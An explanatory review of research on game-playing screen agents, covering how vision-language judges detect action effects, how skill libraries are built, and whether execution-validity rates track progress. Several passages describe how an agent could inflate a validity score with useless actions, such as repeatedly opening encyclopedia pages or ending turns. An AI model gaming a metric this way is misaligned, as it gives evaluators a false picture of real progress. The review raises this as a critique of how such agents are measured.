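The researchers checked the judgements of one model, GUI-Owl-32B, by hand. It was right 80.4% of the time with the old method, in which it judged the plain screenshots in one go, and 87.5% with the new one. Wrong judgements caused 61 of 223 failed runs under the old method, mostly because the model misidentified what had changed, and 27 of 199 under the new one. Even at 87.5% accuracy, the model makes two or three wrong judgements in an average task of 20 steps.

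Most of the improvement came from separating the description from the verdict. The agent completed 37.9% of its tasks with the old method, 38.1% with only the boxes added, 42.1% with only the separation, and 44.8% with both. Across the four models the researchers tried, tasks took about 15% longer with the new method.

A list of differences can't replace a full view of the screen, however. When Ma and colleagues removed the screenshots from the third step and left only the descriptions, the success rate fell to 34.3%, worse than the old method. Banwait noticed a similar problem while developing an agent for ARC-AGI-3. One early design saved space by sending the model only the parts of the board that had changed. In these games, stepping on a floor plate might change an icon on the far side of the screen. When nothing changed near the action, the models kept concluding that the action did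 nothing, and they got stuck in loops.

A VLM can also see a change and misjudge it. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent had to save a picture as "export.jpg" but didn't clear the old text properly, so the name became "export.jpg.jpg". The VLM noticed the doubled ending but judged it harmless. In another, under the old method, an agent filled in the right cell of a spreadsheet but deleted the contents of other cells. The VLM looked only at the target cell and judged the action successful.

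Sometimes two screenshots don't contain enough evidence for anyone to tell what happened between them. Pillai and colleagues recorded people using a Linux desktop and saved screenshots from just before and just after each action, usually about a second apart. A reviewer rejected 1,182 of the 2,732 pairs (43%) because they didn't clearly show what the person had done.

The researchers gave the remaining pairs to eight models and asked which action had taken place. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, recognised clicks well, with an F1 score of 0.96. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false identifications. For keyboard commands its score was only 0.66, and it named the exact keys in 46% of cases. A judge in an agent has an easier task because it is told which action the agent took, but it may encounter ambiguous pairs like those the reviewer removed.

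### Five errors and what helps against them

A designer can lower the pixel threshold, wait longer before taking the second screenshot, or add a VLM judge. A designer can also take two screenshots with no action between them, as a control, to see what changes on its own. The table shows where each remedy should help, based on how it works rather than on experiments.

| Error | Lower threshold | Longer wait | Control | VLM judge |
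|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation counted as an effect | Makes it worse | If the animation ends | If the animation repeats | Often |
| Small change missed | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Delayed effect missed | No | Yes | No | If the screen shows that something is loading |
| Deliberate wait counted as a failure | No | If the awaited event arrives | No | If it knows why the agent is waiting |
| Unrelated change counted as an effect | Makes it worse | Makes it worse | If the change is frequent | Often |

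**Animation.** Suppose the enemy in the card game sways while it waits. If it fills 300 by 300 pixels, its movement could easily change more than 13,824 of them, and a click on the bare table would seem to have had an effect. A control without a click would show the same movement, so the harness could ignore that part of the screen, but it might then miss a real hit on the enemy. EPGA relies on the VLM, which is prompted to disregard temporary effects such as combat animations when detecting new phases.

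**Small changes.** Ma and colleagues describe an agent that had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked the 2, and a text cursor appeared next to it. The VLM detected no change, so the agent clicked again. It did this four times, and the run failed. With the boxes and the separate description, the VLM detected the cursor and the agent finished the task. A cursor 2 pixels wide and 20 high covers 40 pixels, so EPGA's lowest threshold would have to be about 350 times lower to detect it. At that level, almost any flicker would count as an effect.

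Some changes don't appear on the screen. Saving a file may not alter any pixels, and choosing a colour in a drawing program may have no visible effect until the user draws a line. None of the four remedies can detect these changes, so the agent has to take another action that reveals the state, such as drawing a line or reopening the file.

If an agent clicks a link and the harness takes its screenshot before the new page loads, the click seems to have failed. The agent may then click again and accidentally hit something on the new page. Waiting longer solves this but slows down every step. The harness could instead keep taking screenshots until the picture stops changing, but this wouldn't work on a page with a repeating animation. If the effect of the previous action appears between the two control screenshots used to detect background movement, the harness may also dismiss that effect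 as background movement.

Some delays depend on what the agent does next. Liu and colleagues mention monsters that respond to a click only after the player has activated a particular card. Waiting doesn't help in these cases, so EPGA tries combinations of clicks.

Sometimes the right action is to wait, for example for ten seconds while a file downloads. The screen may look the same afterwards, so a pixel test would count the wait as a failure. A VLM that knows the reason for the wait could judge that the outcome matches the description, but under EPGA's prompt it would probably still report no progress. The easiest solution is to exempt the wait command from the test.

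Screenshots can also differ because of changes unrelated to the action. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent clicked a button to sort a browser's history by date, and the clock in the taskbar changed at the same time. If the click had missed, the screenshots would still have differed. A clock that shows minutes changes once a minute, so a one-second control would catch the change only about one time in 60. It is better to mask the clock, as Rudakov and colleagues did with the step counter. Masking doesn't work for a notification, which can appear without warning and cover a large part of the screen, so a VLM has to read it and recognise that the click didn't cause it. A notification is more likely to appear the longer the harness waits for a slow page.

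## How do agents learn which actions work when nobody gives them a list?

An agent that can tell whether a click changed the game can also learn which clicks are worth making. This is hard because a screenshot can contain almost a million pixels to click, and many useful moves take two or three clicks in the right order. Clicking at random doesn't get far. *ARC-AGI-3* checked this by running random players for a million steps and requiring that they complete no level beyond the easy opening ones.

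An agent can reduce the number of actions it has to test by clicking on objects instead of pixels and recording what it has tried. Rudakov and colleagues did both without a language model. The board in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, which allows about 16.8 million sequences of two clicks. Their program divides the board into single-coloured regions and starts with those that look most like buttons. With 20 regions, there would be only 400 two-click sequences. The program also maps the screens it has seen, records which clicks it has tried on each, and goes to the nearest screen with untried clicks. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 levels across three private games, compared with 6 for random clicking and 5 for an agent that used GPT-4.1.

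A bug in the program showed how much the record matters. The program failed to mark actions as tried if they reset the level. Whenever one of these was the nearest action not marked as tried, the program chose it again and again. It completed 12 private levels in the official test, but a median of 16 with the bug fixed and a full eight-hour run.

This approach relies on the agent seeing exactly the same screen twice. In a commercial game, enemies move and cards come in a random order, so an agent has to recognise situations that are similar but not identical. Overlapping groups of researchers have built three agents that try to do this in *Slay the Spire* and *Civilization V*.

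### Building skills one click at a time

*Rethinking Agent Design* (Du, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the Bottom-Up Agent, which starts with an empty library of skills. A skill is a fixed sequence of mouse actions with a short description that the VLM writes.

The agent begins with single actions and stores those that visibly change the screen. It then adds a random action to the end of a stored skill and keeps the longer sequence if that also has a recognisable effect. In the card game, clicking Strike might highlight the card, and clicking the enemy would then play it. The agent can find this pair because the first click has a visible effect, but it would have more trouble with a sequence whose first step changes nothing on the screen.

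On each turn, the VLM picks skills that seem to fit the situation. The agent then chooses among them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances reusing options that have worked well with trying options it has rarely used. Afterwards, the VLM compares the screenshots with the skill's description. The agent removes or rewrites skills that repeatedly do badly.

Du and colleagues tracked the library over four rounds of 100 steps in *Slay the Spire*, as it grew from zero to 111 skills. The Execution-Responsive Rate (ERR) rose from 93% to 97%, and the agent cleared six floors of the game's tower in the first round and eight in the last. These gains are small enough that luck could explain some of them.

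Removing the filter that discards actions with no visible effect lowered the ERR from 93% to 89%, and the agent cleared five floors instead of six. Removing tree search lowered the ERR to 65%, and the agent cleared only one floor. So in this test, choosing well among stored skills mattered much more than filtering out the useless ones.

The skills are recordings and take no parameters, such as "whichever card I want to play" or "whichever enemy is weakest". Du and colleagues also note that the agent may fail to reward defensive or preparatory moves, because their effects on the screen are often subtle or delayed.

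### Linking screens that look alike

Tang and colleagues introduced SAG-Agent in October 2025 to solve two problems with the Bottom-Up Agent. The Bottom-Up Agent tends to use only what it learned on the most similar earlier screen, and it undervalues moves whose benefits come later. SAG-Agent therefore stores its experience in a graph, a network of points connected by lines.

Each point represents a type of screen. The agent uses CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and compares two screens by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. Above 0.95, it treats the screens as the same point. Between 0.88 and 0.95, it keeps them separate but links them as similar. It also draws an arrow between two points when a skill leads from the first screen to the second.

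If the agent meets a new enemy and the screen resembles earlier fights, it follows the similarity links and collects the skills that worked in those fights. It tries up to five of them. If none succeeds, it asks the VLM to choose from the wider library, and if nothing there fits, it goes back to exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a skill for playing a defensive card failed, but the next one the agent tried, a two-click attack, worked.

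The results depend heavily on the two similarity thresholds. With the values above, the agent sorted the screens in *Slay the Spire* into 29 types and cleared 16 floors. With looser thresholds (0.85 and 0.80), it found four types and cleared four floors. With stricter ones (0.99 and 0.90), it found 155 types and cleared 12 floors.

The links are meant to connect screens that work the same way, but CLIP compares how screens look. In the card game, a screen with one unit of energy looks almost the same as a screen with two, so the agent would probably merge them even though Heavy Blow is legal on only one.

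Each arrow has a weight that affects how often the agent tries the skill:

w = sigmoid(0.7·Δ + 0.3·φ/(φ + 5)).

Here Δ is the share of pixels that changed, and φ is the skill's fitness, a score for how well it has worked so far. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. But if the fitness isn't negative, the sum in the brackets is between 0 and 1, so the weight can only range from 0.5 to 0.73. At this stage, the agent therefore tries its best skill at most about one and a half times as often as its worst.

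The reward for using a skill has four parts:

| Part | When the agent earns it |
|---|---|
| Progress | The VLM judges that the skill advanced the game |
| Semantic | The VLM judges that the outcome matched the skill's description |
| State value | The new screen has more, or better, known skills than the old one |
| Novelty | 1 point for a new type of screen, 0.015 for a known one |

The agent calculates the state value by adding up the weights of the arrows leaving the new screen and subtracting the weights of those leaving the old one. If every weight is 0.6, moving from a screen with three known skills to a screen with five earns 5 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. This can reward a move that achieves nothing by itself but gives the agent more options. Going back loses 1.2 points, so the agent can't build up points by switching back and forth. But since all the weights are similar, the state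 value mostly measures how many skills the agent knows on a screen, not how good they are.

Tang and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran each version for 100 steps of *Civilization V*, where the agent develops technologies over successive turns.

| Version | Turns played | Technologies | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65 | 10 | 89% |
| Without state value | 39 | 4 | 87% |
| Without novelty | 23 | 2 | 81% |
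| Without state value or novelty | 35 | 3 | 79% |
| Without progress or semantic | 14 | 1 | 59% |
| Without links or merging | 15 | 1 | 64% |

The two VLM judgements seem to matter most. Oddly, the agent did better with both state value and novelty removed than with only novelty removed. Perhaps the state value is misleading when nothing pushes the agent to explore, or perhaps the difference is due to chance. The last row is also hard to interpret because removing the links distorted the reward. Without merging, the agent recorded 672 types of screen instead of 26 and earned the novelty reward for each.

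Tang and colleagues point out that the agent can assign value to actions that barely change the picture. Ending a turn in *Civilization V* scored 2.038 points even though the share of changed pixels rounded to zero. Most of those points probably came from the two VLM judgements. The VLM may have detected a small change, such as a new turn number, but it may also have relied on the skill's description.

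### How EPGA learns

EPGA, described by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, added a more active search for new objects. New cards, monsters and menus keep appearing as these games go on, and an agent that doesn't learn to recognise them gets stuck. EPGA also keeps a written summary of the game's progress. All six of its researchers had worked on SAG-Agent.

EPGA repeats the following cycle:

1. **Recognise known objects.** Like SAG-Agent, EPGA searches the screenshot for its stored picture of each object, trying five slightly different angles. This is called template matching.
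2. **Look for new objects.** If the screen has changed a lot, the game has entered a new phase or EPGA recognises nothing, a VLM names up to three new things that might respond to a click and estimates where they are.
3. **Click them and keep those that respond.** If enough of the screen changes, EPGA cuts out a picture of the object. The VLM checks that the picture fits the name, and a program checks that it isn't too similar to a stored one.
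4. **Retrieve actions from similar screens.** EPGA stores related actions in clusters, each with a typical screenshot. It uses CLIP to find clusters from screens like the current one.
5. **Choose an action.** The VLM chooses a cluster, and a formula helps to choose an action within it.
6. **Judge the result.** The VLM judge described earlier checks for a match and for progress.
7. **Raise the score.** If both answers are yes, the action's fitness goes up by one. Actions that helped the game reach a new phase get extra points.
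8. **Suspend or prune what fails.** If nothing in a cluster works, EPGA suspends it until the game changes significantly. It deletes actions that it has tried many times with little success.

If no stored action fits, EPGA builds a new one by taking an existing sequence and adding a click on another visible object. If the screen changes, the VLM names the new sequence and adds it to a cluster.

New objects can appear faster than EPGA learns to use them, because each one can combine with all the others. EPGA therefore aims for five or six actions per object. It pauses the search for objects when the ratio is above that range, and pauses the search for actions when the ratio is below it. After three rounds of play, EPGA had found 212 valid actions, compared with 119 for a version without this rule.

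### Choosing between known actions

Always choosing the action with the best record would stop the agent from discovering better ones. EPGA uses a version of a standard formula, Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees (UCT), that gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried:

UCT(a) = f + c·√(ln N / n) + (1 − Comp)·λ.

Here f is the action's fitness, n is the number of times EPGA has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across the cluster. The constant c, which EPGA sets to 5, controls the size of the bonus. Comp is the share of the required objects that EPGA can see. Liu and colleagues call the last term a penalty but give no value for λ. Since the formula adds this term, λ must be negative for it to act as a penalty.

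Suppose a cluster has had 20 tries in total, and λ is −5 (an invented value). Action A has a fitness of 4 after 10 tries, but only half of its objects are visible. Action B has a fitness of 2 after 4 tries, and all its objects are visible.

| | Fitness | Bonus | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 4 | 2.74 | −2.5 | 4.24 |
| Action B | 2 | 4.33 | 0 | 6.33 |

Without the penalty, A would score 6.74 and beat B, but the penalty puts B well ahead. EPGA then turns the scores into probabilities, so it sometimes chooses the lower-scoring option. At its initial setting, with only these two options, it would choose B about 80% of the time. In practice, the same draw also includes the option of exploring for a new action.

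The penalty works as a rough check of preconditions. It stops the agent from trying to attack a monster that isn't there, but it only checks whether the required objects are visible. If Heavy Blow is in the hand and the enemy is on the screen, Comp is 1 even when the player lacks the resources to play the card.

The fitness term also differs from the standard formula, which uses an action's average result. EPGA adds a point for each success, so f keeps growing. If the scores in the example come only from ordinary successes, A succeeded in four tries out of ten and B in two out of four. B has the better success rate, but A has the higher fitness because it has had more tries. Over a long game, this could make the agent keep choosing actions that have often worked before, even when others would work better. After 400 tries in a cluster, an action tried only once gets a bonus of about 12, which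 is too small to rank it above an action that has succeeded 40 times.

### Which parts of EPGA matter

Liu and colleagues removed one part of EPGA at a time and ran each version on *Slay the Spire*. The last column shows how many of the objects the agent stored were valid.

| Version | Floors cleared | ERR | Valid objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16 | 98.7% | 89 of 100 |
| Without memory | 1 | 48.5% | None stored |
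| Without action updating | 1 | 45.7% | 7 of 31 |
| Without object discovery | 6 | 94.4% | 30 supplied in advance |
| Without process tracking | 13 | 91.0% | 67 of 113 |
| Without the key-action preference | 10 | 77.3% | 74 of 86 |

Storing actions is of little use unless the agent also learns from their results. The version without action updating stored actions but ignored how they had worked out when choosing among them, and it did no better than the version that stored nothing.

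The version without object discovery could use only the 30 objects it received at the start. Nearly all its actions still changed the game, but it couldn't use new cards or potions and stalled at the sixth floor. Without process tracking, the agent stored more objects than the full system, but fewer of them were valid. Liu and colleagues say this is because it kept searching for objects when it didn't need to.

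The last row is harder to explain. The key-action preference gives extra points to actions that move the game into a new phase, so it makes sense that the agent clears fewer floors without it. But Liu and colleagues don't explain why the ERR also falls by 21 points, or report how much the reduced versions' results varied between runs.

### Remembering what failed

EPGA deletes an action that keeps failing, but it doesn't work out why it failed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, built an agent called XENON that makes a simple attempt to do so. *Minecraft* is a game in which players collect materials and turn them into tools. To obtain an item, XENON needs the right materials and the right one of three actions (mine, craft or smelt). After each attempt, it learns only whether it got the item.

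XENON counts the successes S and failures F of each action for each item. It rules out an action when

F ≥ S + 2,

so an action that has never worked is out after two failures. XENON then removes it from the options that it shows the language model. Once an action has worked and has a good enough record, XENON reuses it without asking the model.

If XENON has ruled out all three actions for an item, it infers that its prediction of the required materials was wrong. It looks up items with similar names that it has already obtained, predicts that the new item needs similar materials, and clears the failure counts so that it can try every action again. For example, an agent trying to obtain an iron shovel might copy the materials for an iron pickaxe.

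A more common approach is to tell the model that it failed and ask it to reflect, but the model can misdiagnose the failure. Lee and colleagues describe a model with 7 billion parameters that tried to mine an iron nugget, which players have to craft. Its written analysis blamed a lack of iron ore, although its inventory contained two pieces, and it then chose to mine the nugget again.

The researchers compared the two approaches in a text version of *Minecraft*, with the normal rules and with altered rules about which action produces which item. The table shows the share of 67 items for which the agent had learned the correct materials after 3,000 steps. All three versions used XENON's method for correcting beliefs about materials.

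| How the agent corrected its choice of action | Normal rules | Altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| By counting failures | 97% | 97% |
| By the model's own reflection | 93% | 12% |
| Not at all | 84% | 12% |

With the normal rules, reflection worked almost as well as counting, probably because the model already contained a lot of information about *Minecraft*. When the rules contradicted that information, reflection was no better than no correction. In a cooking game, XENON succeeded in every episode, compared with 75% for an agent that relied on reflection. All these tests used the same small model, so reflection might work better with a larger one.

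The method used by XENON, Lee and colleagues' agent, would be hard to transfer to an agent that acts through the screen. XENON has three actions and must fail at least twice with each, so it needs at least six failures before it questions its beliefs about the materials. This is practical with three options but not with thousands of possible clicks. XENON also gets a reliable signal of success, while EPGA has to rely on a VLM's judgement of two screenshots.

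Both agents can also misjudge a good action because they carried it out badly. XENON relies on a separate controller to move around and collect things. It learned the materials for about 90% of the items with a capable controller, but only about 60% with a weaker one. A few misclicks could also lead a screen agent to conclude that a useful card doesn't help.

### The cost of trial and error

Learning this way is slow. Du and colleagues estimate that the Bottom-Up Agent needs 2 to 2.5 times as many interactions as agents with prior knowledge to make comparable progress. It also takes about 12 hours to complete 1,000 steps, while those agents take 6. If both estimates are right, the Bottom-Up Agent needs four to five times as long to make the same progress.

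SAG-Agent averaged 158 seconds per step in *Slay the Spire*. One of its games lasted 210 steps before its character died, which would take about nine hours at that speed. EPGA's language-model use cost about $3 per 100 steps in the same game.

Some of this effort goes into actions that change the screen but not the game. *Civilization V* contains an encyclopedia, the Civilopedia, with pages about its units, buildings and rules. Four of the ten clusters that EPGA explored most often in this game involved browsing the Civilopedia, and they accounted for 75 of the ten clusters' 177 explorations. A human player might learn from these pages, but EPGA's memory stores objects, actions and the progress of the game, not facts about the rules. The judge shouldn't count browsing as progress, but the agent has to try browsing to find that out.

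Trying unknown actions can also do harm. In *Slay the Spire*, a bad experiment can kill the character and end the run, which is partly why Du and colleagues limited their training rounds to 100 steps. They also note that such games have no reliable way to return to an earlier position, which makes it hard to retest a skill under the same conditions. In ordinary software, clicking an unknown button could send a message or delete a file, so this kind of learning is much safer in a game or a test copy.

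ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by counting their actions. Its designers argue that a player who needs fewer actions learns from less data and takes fewer risks. An agent can think for any length of time between actions without losing points, so SAG-Agent's 158 seconds per step would not lower its score, but every exploratory click would count as an action.

### What the agents know at the start

The researchers call their agents "zero-prior", meaning that the agents start without knowledge of the game, but they disagree about which agents qualify. Tang and colleagues list SAG-Agent and the Bottom-Up Agent as zero-prior. Liu and colleagues repeat the same scores but list both agents as having prior knowledge, because they think the agents depend on a predefined set of objects. Yet the Tang and Du papers each describe an agent that starts with an empty library and finds objects with an image-segmentation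 model.

EPGA has built-in knowledge too. Its prompts tell the VLM that it is looking at a game, suggest names such as "attack", "defend" and "shop", and recommend collecting items and bonuses before moving on. They also tell it to ignore decorations and status icons and treat a new phase of a boss fight or a completed quest as progress. These hints are sensible for many games but would be less useful in a spreadsheet. The researchers also chose the pixel thresholds and the ratio of actions to objects.

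The largest source of prior knowledge is probably the VLM itself. The Bottom-Up Agent's prompts don't include the name of the game, but *Slay the Spire* and *Civilization V* are popular, and the internet text used to train the VLM very likely included guides to both. The VLM may therefore encode what a card does before the agent first plays it. So the experiments show that an agent can learn to operate these games without a prepared list of actions, but not that it can learn their rules from nothing. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of that, because its designers avoided words, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games.

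All three agents also used an old model, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for their main experiments. Du and colleagues found that models of that time could often describe the screen correctly but failed to carry out two or three precise actions in a row, such as dragging a card onto a monster. A library of stored pictures and tested clicks helps with this weakness. Newer models have become much better at unfamiliar games, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows. A current model might need far fewer trial clicks, and some of EPGA's parts might then add little. The GPT-4o experiments don't show how much of EPGA's advantage comes from compensating for a weak model.

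## What does an execution-validity rate measure, and does it track success?

EPGA's actions changed the game 98.73% of the time in *Slay the Spire* and 94.31% of the time in *Civilization V*. Liu and colleagues present these figures as evidence of reliable execution. But an agent can score highly by taking valid but useless actions. The meaning of the percentage also depends on what counts as an action and what happens after an invalid one.

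### What the rates count

As a formula, the Execution-Responsive Rate (ERR) that Tang and colleagues use is:

ERR = 100 × (predicted actions that lead to a valid transition) / (all predicted actions).

Liu and colleagues write "meaningful" instead of "valid", but they repeat Tang and colleagues' scores for earlier agents, so the two words presumably mean the same thing. The definition doesn't specify the test for validity, which could be a pixel threshold, a VLM's judgement or a person's.

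The test behind SAG-Agent's ERR is probably more lenient than EPGA's threshold. Tang and colleagues list four skills that earned high rewards but barely changed the screen. Ending a turn changed about 0% of the pixels, moving a worker 1.2%, and two card attacks 1.1% and 1.5%. EPGA's lowest threshold is 1.5%, so three of the four would fall below it. But in one round of 100 steps, SAG-Agent played 115 turns of *Civilization V* with an ERR of 94%. It must have ended turns constantly, and its ERR would have been much lower if ending a turn had usually failed the test.

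The definition also leaves open what counts as one action. If a three-click sequence stored by SAG-Agent or EPGA counts as one valid action because the screen changed by the end, ERR does not count a missed click in the middle. The stored actions have already worked at least once, and before choosing an action, SAG-Agent removes any whose objects are unavailable. A high ERR is therefore partly a result of this filtering.

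Other researchers use similar rates but define them differently. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on arcade-style games drawn as text maps and reports a "meaningful step ratio". Huang and colleagues (2022) reported executability for household tasks.

| Rate | What passes | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-move rate | A move that the rules allow | All proposed moves |
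| Executability | A plan that the simulator can parse and whose steps all have their preconditions met | All plans, each tried in seven simulated homes |
| Meaningful step ratio | A step that changes the reward or visibly changes the game world, with some exceptions | All steps |
| ERR | An action that leads to a valid transition | All predicted actions |

The meaningful step ratio is stricter than a simple check for change. Li and colleagues exclude doing nothing, repeating an action that has no effect, and moves that cancel each other out within the last four steps, such as going left and then right. These exclusions stop an agent from raising its score by pacing back and forth, but they also penalise an agent that waits for a good reason or backs out of a dead end.

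Executability is the percentage of whole plans that can be executed, so one invalid step makes a plan non-executable. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 95% chance of being valid, and the steps are independent, the whole plan is executable only 60% of the time. This makes it hard to compare models whose plans differ in length. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, 39.4% of GPT-2's plans were executable, compared with 7.8% of the much larger GPT-3's. But GPT-2's plans averaged 4.2 steps and GPT-3's averaged 9.7. If steps failed independently, both models would have had a validity rate of roughly 80% per step. Independence is only a rough assumption, because many of GPT-2's executable plans repeated the example from the prompt.

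### ERR and progress in two games

The published comparisons of SAG-Agent and EPGA include both ERR and a measure of progress. In the table below, "help" means the model received a list of important objects and what they do. The list has 59 entries for *Slay the Spire* and 46 for *Civilization V*. UI-TARS-1.5 is a model trained to operate graphical interfaces.

| Agent | *Slay the Spire*: ERR | Floors cleared | *Civilization V*: ERR | Turns survived |
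|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with help | 49% | 8.33 | 57% | 14.67 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 1 | 37% | 6.33 |
| Claude 3.7 with help | 79% | 1 | 92% | 19.33 |
| Claude 3.7 | 28% | 1 | 15% | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 with help | 54% | 1 | 92% | 11.33 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 82% | 1 | 63% | 0 |
| Bottom-Up Agent | 98% | 14.33 | 92% | 59.67 |
| SAG-Agent | 98% | 15.67 | 93% | 107.33 |
| EPGA | 98.73% | 16 | 94.31% | 113.33 |

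The agents with the highest ERR made the most progress, but the relationship is much weaker among the rest. In *Slay the Spire*, GPT-4o with help cleared eight floors even though about half of its actions failed, while UI-TARS-1.5 without help had an ERR of 82% and cleared one floor. In *Civilization V*, UI-TARS-1.5 with help and the Bottom-Up Agent both had an ERR of 92%, but UI-TARS-1.5 survived 11 turns and the Bottom-Up Agent survived 60. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that UI-TARS-1.5 failed to turn its executable actions into strategic results.

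A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Across the nine rows, the correlation between ERR and progress is 0.69 in *Slay the Spire* and 0.86 in *Civilization V*. Without the three agents that learn their own actions, it falls to −0.39 and 0.59. These figures are rough, since there are few rows and five agents tied at one floor, but they suggest that much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the learning agents and the others. The learning agents have memory, tested skills and a way of choosing between those skills, any of which could improve both ERR and progress.

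ERR also stops being informative near the top of its range. SAG-Agent's ERR in *Civilization V* was only one point higher than the Bottom-Up Agent's, but SAG-Agent survived almost twice as many turns. In a full 500-step game of *Slay the Spire*, the difference between 98% and 98.73% would be about four actions.

The number of turns survived is a weak measure of success. An agent could play many turns of *Civilization V* by repeatedly ending the turn, which would also give it a high ERR. The number of technologies unlocked is a somewhat better measure, though research advances as turns pass. On average, UI-TARS-1.5 with help unlocked 1.33 technologies, the Bottom-Up Agent 8.66, SAG-Agent 13.33 and EPGA 15.33.

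### How much evidence this is

The SAG-Agent and EPGA papers share most of their data, so their comparisons are not independent. Nine rows, including one for an agent with no ERR, have the same averages in both papers and should count as one set of results. The only discrepancy is a standard deviation for Claude 3.7, which Tang and colleagues give as 0.3 (30 percentage points) and Liu and colleagues give as 3 points. This looks like a corrected typing error.

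For these results, Tang and colleagues report three episodes per game, but Liu and colleagues report five runs for every configuration. The averages fit three runs better. Floors, turns and technologies are counted in whole numbers, so an average over five runs must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. GPT-4o's average of 8.33 floors doesn't, but it matches 25 floors over three runs. EPGA's averages of 113.33 turns and 15.33 technologies also fit three runs and not five.

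There are too few runs to tell whether EPGA is better than SAG-Agent. EPGA survived 113 turns on average (standard deviation 10), and SAG-Agent survived 107 (standard deviation 7). Their averages in *Slay the Spire* are even closer, at 16 and 15.67 floors. But the Bottom-Up Agent's 60 turns and UI-TARS-1.5's 11 differ by far more than the variation between runs.

The papers' disagreement over whether the Bottom-Up Agent and SAG-Agent had prior knowledge also affects whether prior knowledge appears to raise ERR in the *Slay the Spire* results. Leaving out EPGA, the average ERR is 61% with prior knowledge and 76% without it under Tang and colleagues' labels, which class both agents as having none. Under Liu and colleagues' labels, the two averages are swapped.

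Comparing each model's ERR with and without help is safer. Help raised Claude 3.7's ERR in both games. It lowered GPT-4o's and UI-TARS-1.5's in *Slay the Spire* and raised them in *Civilization V*. The drops may have occurred because a list of 59 objects led the models to look for ones that weren't on the screen, but neither paper tests this.

### Valid actions that achieve nothing

When EPGA browsed the Civilopedia, the encyclopedia in *Civilization V*, the screen changed but the game did not advance. The three action clusters named after the Civilopedia account for 60 of the 177 explorations mentioned earlier, compared with 29 for the two clusters for ending a turn.

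These are counts of how often EPGA looked for new actions in each cluster, not the share of its playing time it spent browsing, but they do show that such actions are easy to find. Opening an encyclopedia page changes a large part of the screen, so it would pass almost any test for change. An agent that only opened and closed the Civilopedia could have an ERR of 100% without ever finishing a turn. Li and colleagues' rule about moves that cancel out would catch this behaviour if adapted to menus, but it wouldn't catch an agent that kept opening new pages.

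Even with those stricter rules, a high rate doesn't guarantee success. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 118 games, with up to five levels per game and one attempt at each level. On average, 49.71% of its steps were meaningful, but it won only 10.27% of the time. The results for individual games vary widely:

| Game | Meaningful steps | Levels won |
|---|---|---|
| *Plants* | 93.1% | 0% |
| *Bomberman* | 86.4% | 0% |
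| *Butterflies* | 76.4% | 80% |
| *Deceptizelda* | 32.6% | 100% |
| *Surround* | 22.1% | 100% |

Some of this variation comes from the games. One game may need constant activity and still be hard to win, while another needs only a few correct moves. So comparing rates between games makes little sense, and a model's average rate depends heavily on which games the researchers include.

Li and colleagues also make the ratio a quarter of their overall score, alongside the win rate, the reward and a measure of speed. As a result, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.318 out of 1 in *Plants* without winning a level. About three quarters of that score came from its high share of meaningful steps. If a validity rate is part of the measure of success, the two will correlate even when valid actions don't help.

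A valid action can also do more harm than an invalid one. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on three puzzle games using a solver, a program that can work out how to win from a given position. In Minesweeper, revealing a mined square is a legal action that changes the board and loses the game. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

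The solver gives each position s a number N(s), the minimum amount of work left before a win. In Sokoban, this is the number of moves. Wang and colleagues score an action by how much it reduces that number:

N(s) − N(s′).

Suppose a Sokoban puzzle is ten moves from a solution. A move along the shortest route scores 1. Walking into a wall leaves the position unchanged and scores 0. Pushing a box into a corner that makes the puzzle unsolvable scores −10, because the ten-move solution is lost. A validity rate would count that push as a success and the harmless bump as a failure.

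CAST uses these scores for training, but they would also measure progress well in any game that has a solver. *Slay the Spire* and *Civilization V* don't come with one, so EPGA and SAG-Agent need a VLM to judge progress.

### What happens after an invalid action

How much an invalid action matters depends on whether the agent can recover from it. Suppose each action is valid with probability p, independently of the others. If a single invalid action loses the game, the agent needs n valid actions in a row, which has probability pⁿ. If the agent can retry without penalty, it needs n/p attempts on average to complete n valid actions. The table shows both values for 100 actions.

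| Validity rate | Chance that 100 actions are all valid | Average attempts for 100 valid actions |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | Practically zero | 204 |
| 90% | 0.003% | 111 |
| 94.31% | 0.3% | 106 |
| 98% | 13% | 102 |
| 98.73% | 28% | 101 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 100 |

An agent with a rate of 98% would lose most 100-action games under the strict rule, but its mistakes would hardly matter if it could retry without penalty. *Slay the Spire* waits for the player, so a click that misses normally uses up only time and one of the agent's 500 steps. This helps to explain how GPT-4o cleared eight floors with an ERR of 49%.

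Real failures are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands the screen may repeat the same invalid action many times, as the agent in the subscript example did when it clicked the "2" four times. Two agents with the same execution-validity rate can therefore behave differently. One might make a few scattered mistakes and recover from each, while the other makes none until it gets permanently stuck.

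Many environments use a rule between these two extremes, in which an agent loses a turn if its action is invalid. Wang and colleagues describe such a rule for CAST in an appendix, where the position stays the same and the agent gets a short message to help it correct the action. In the main text, however, they list an illegal move among the things that end a game.

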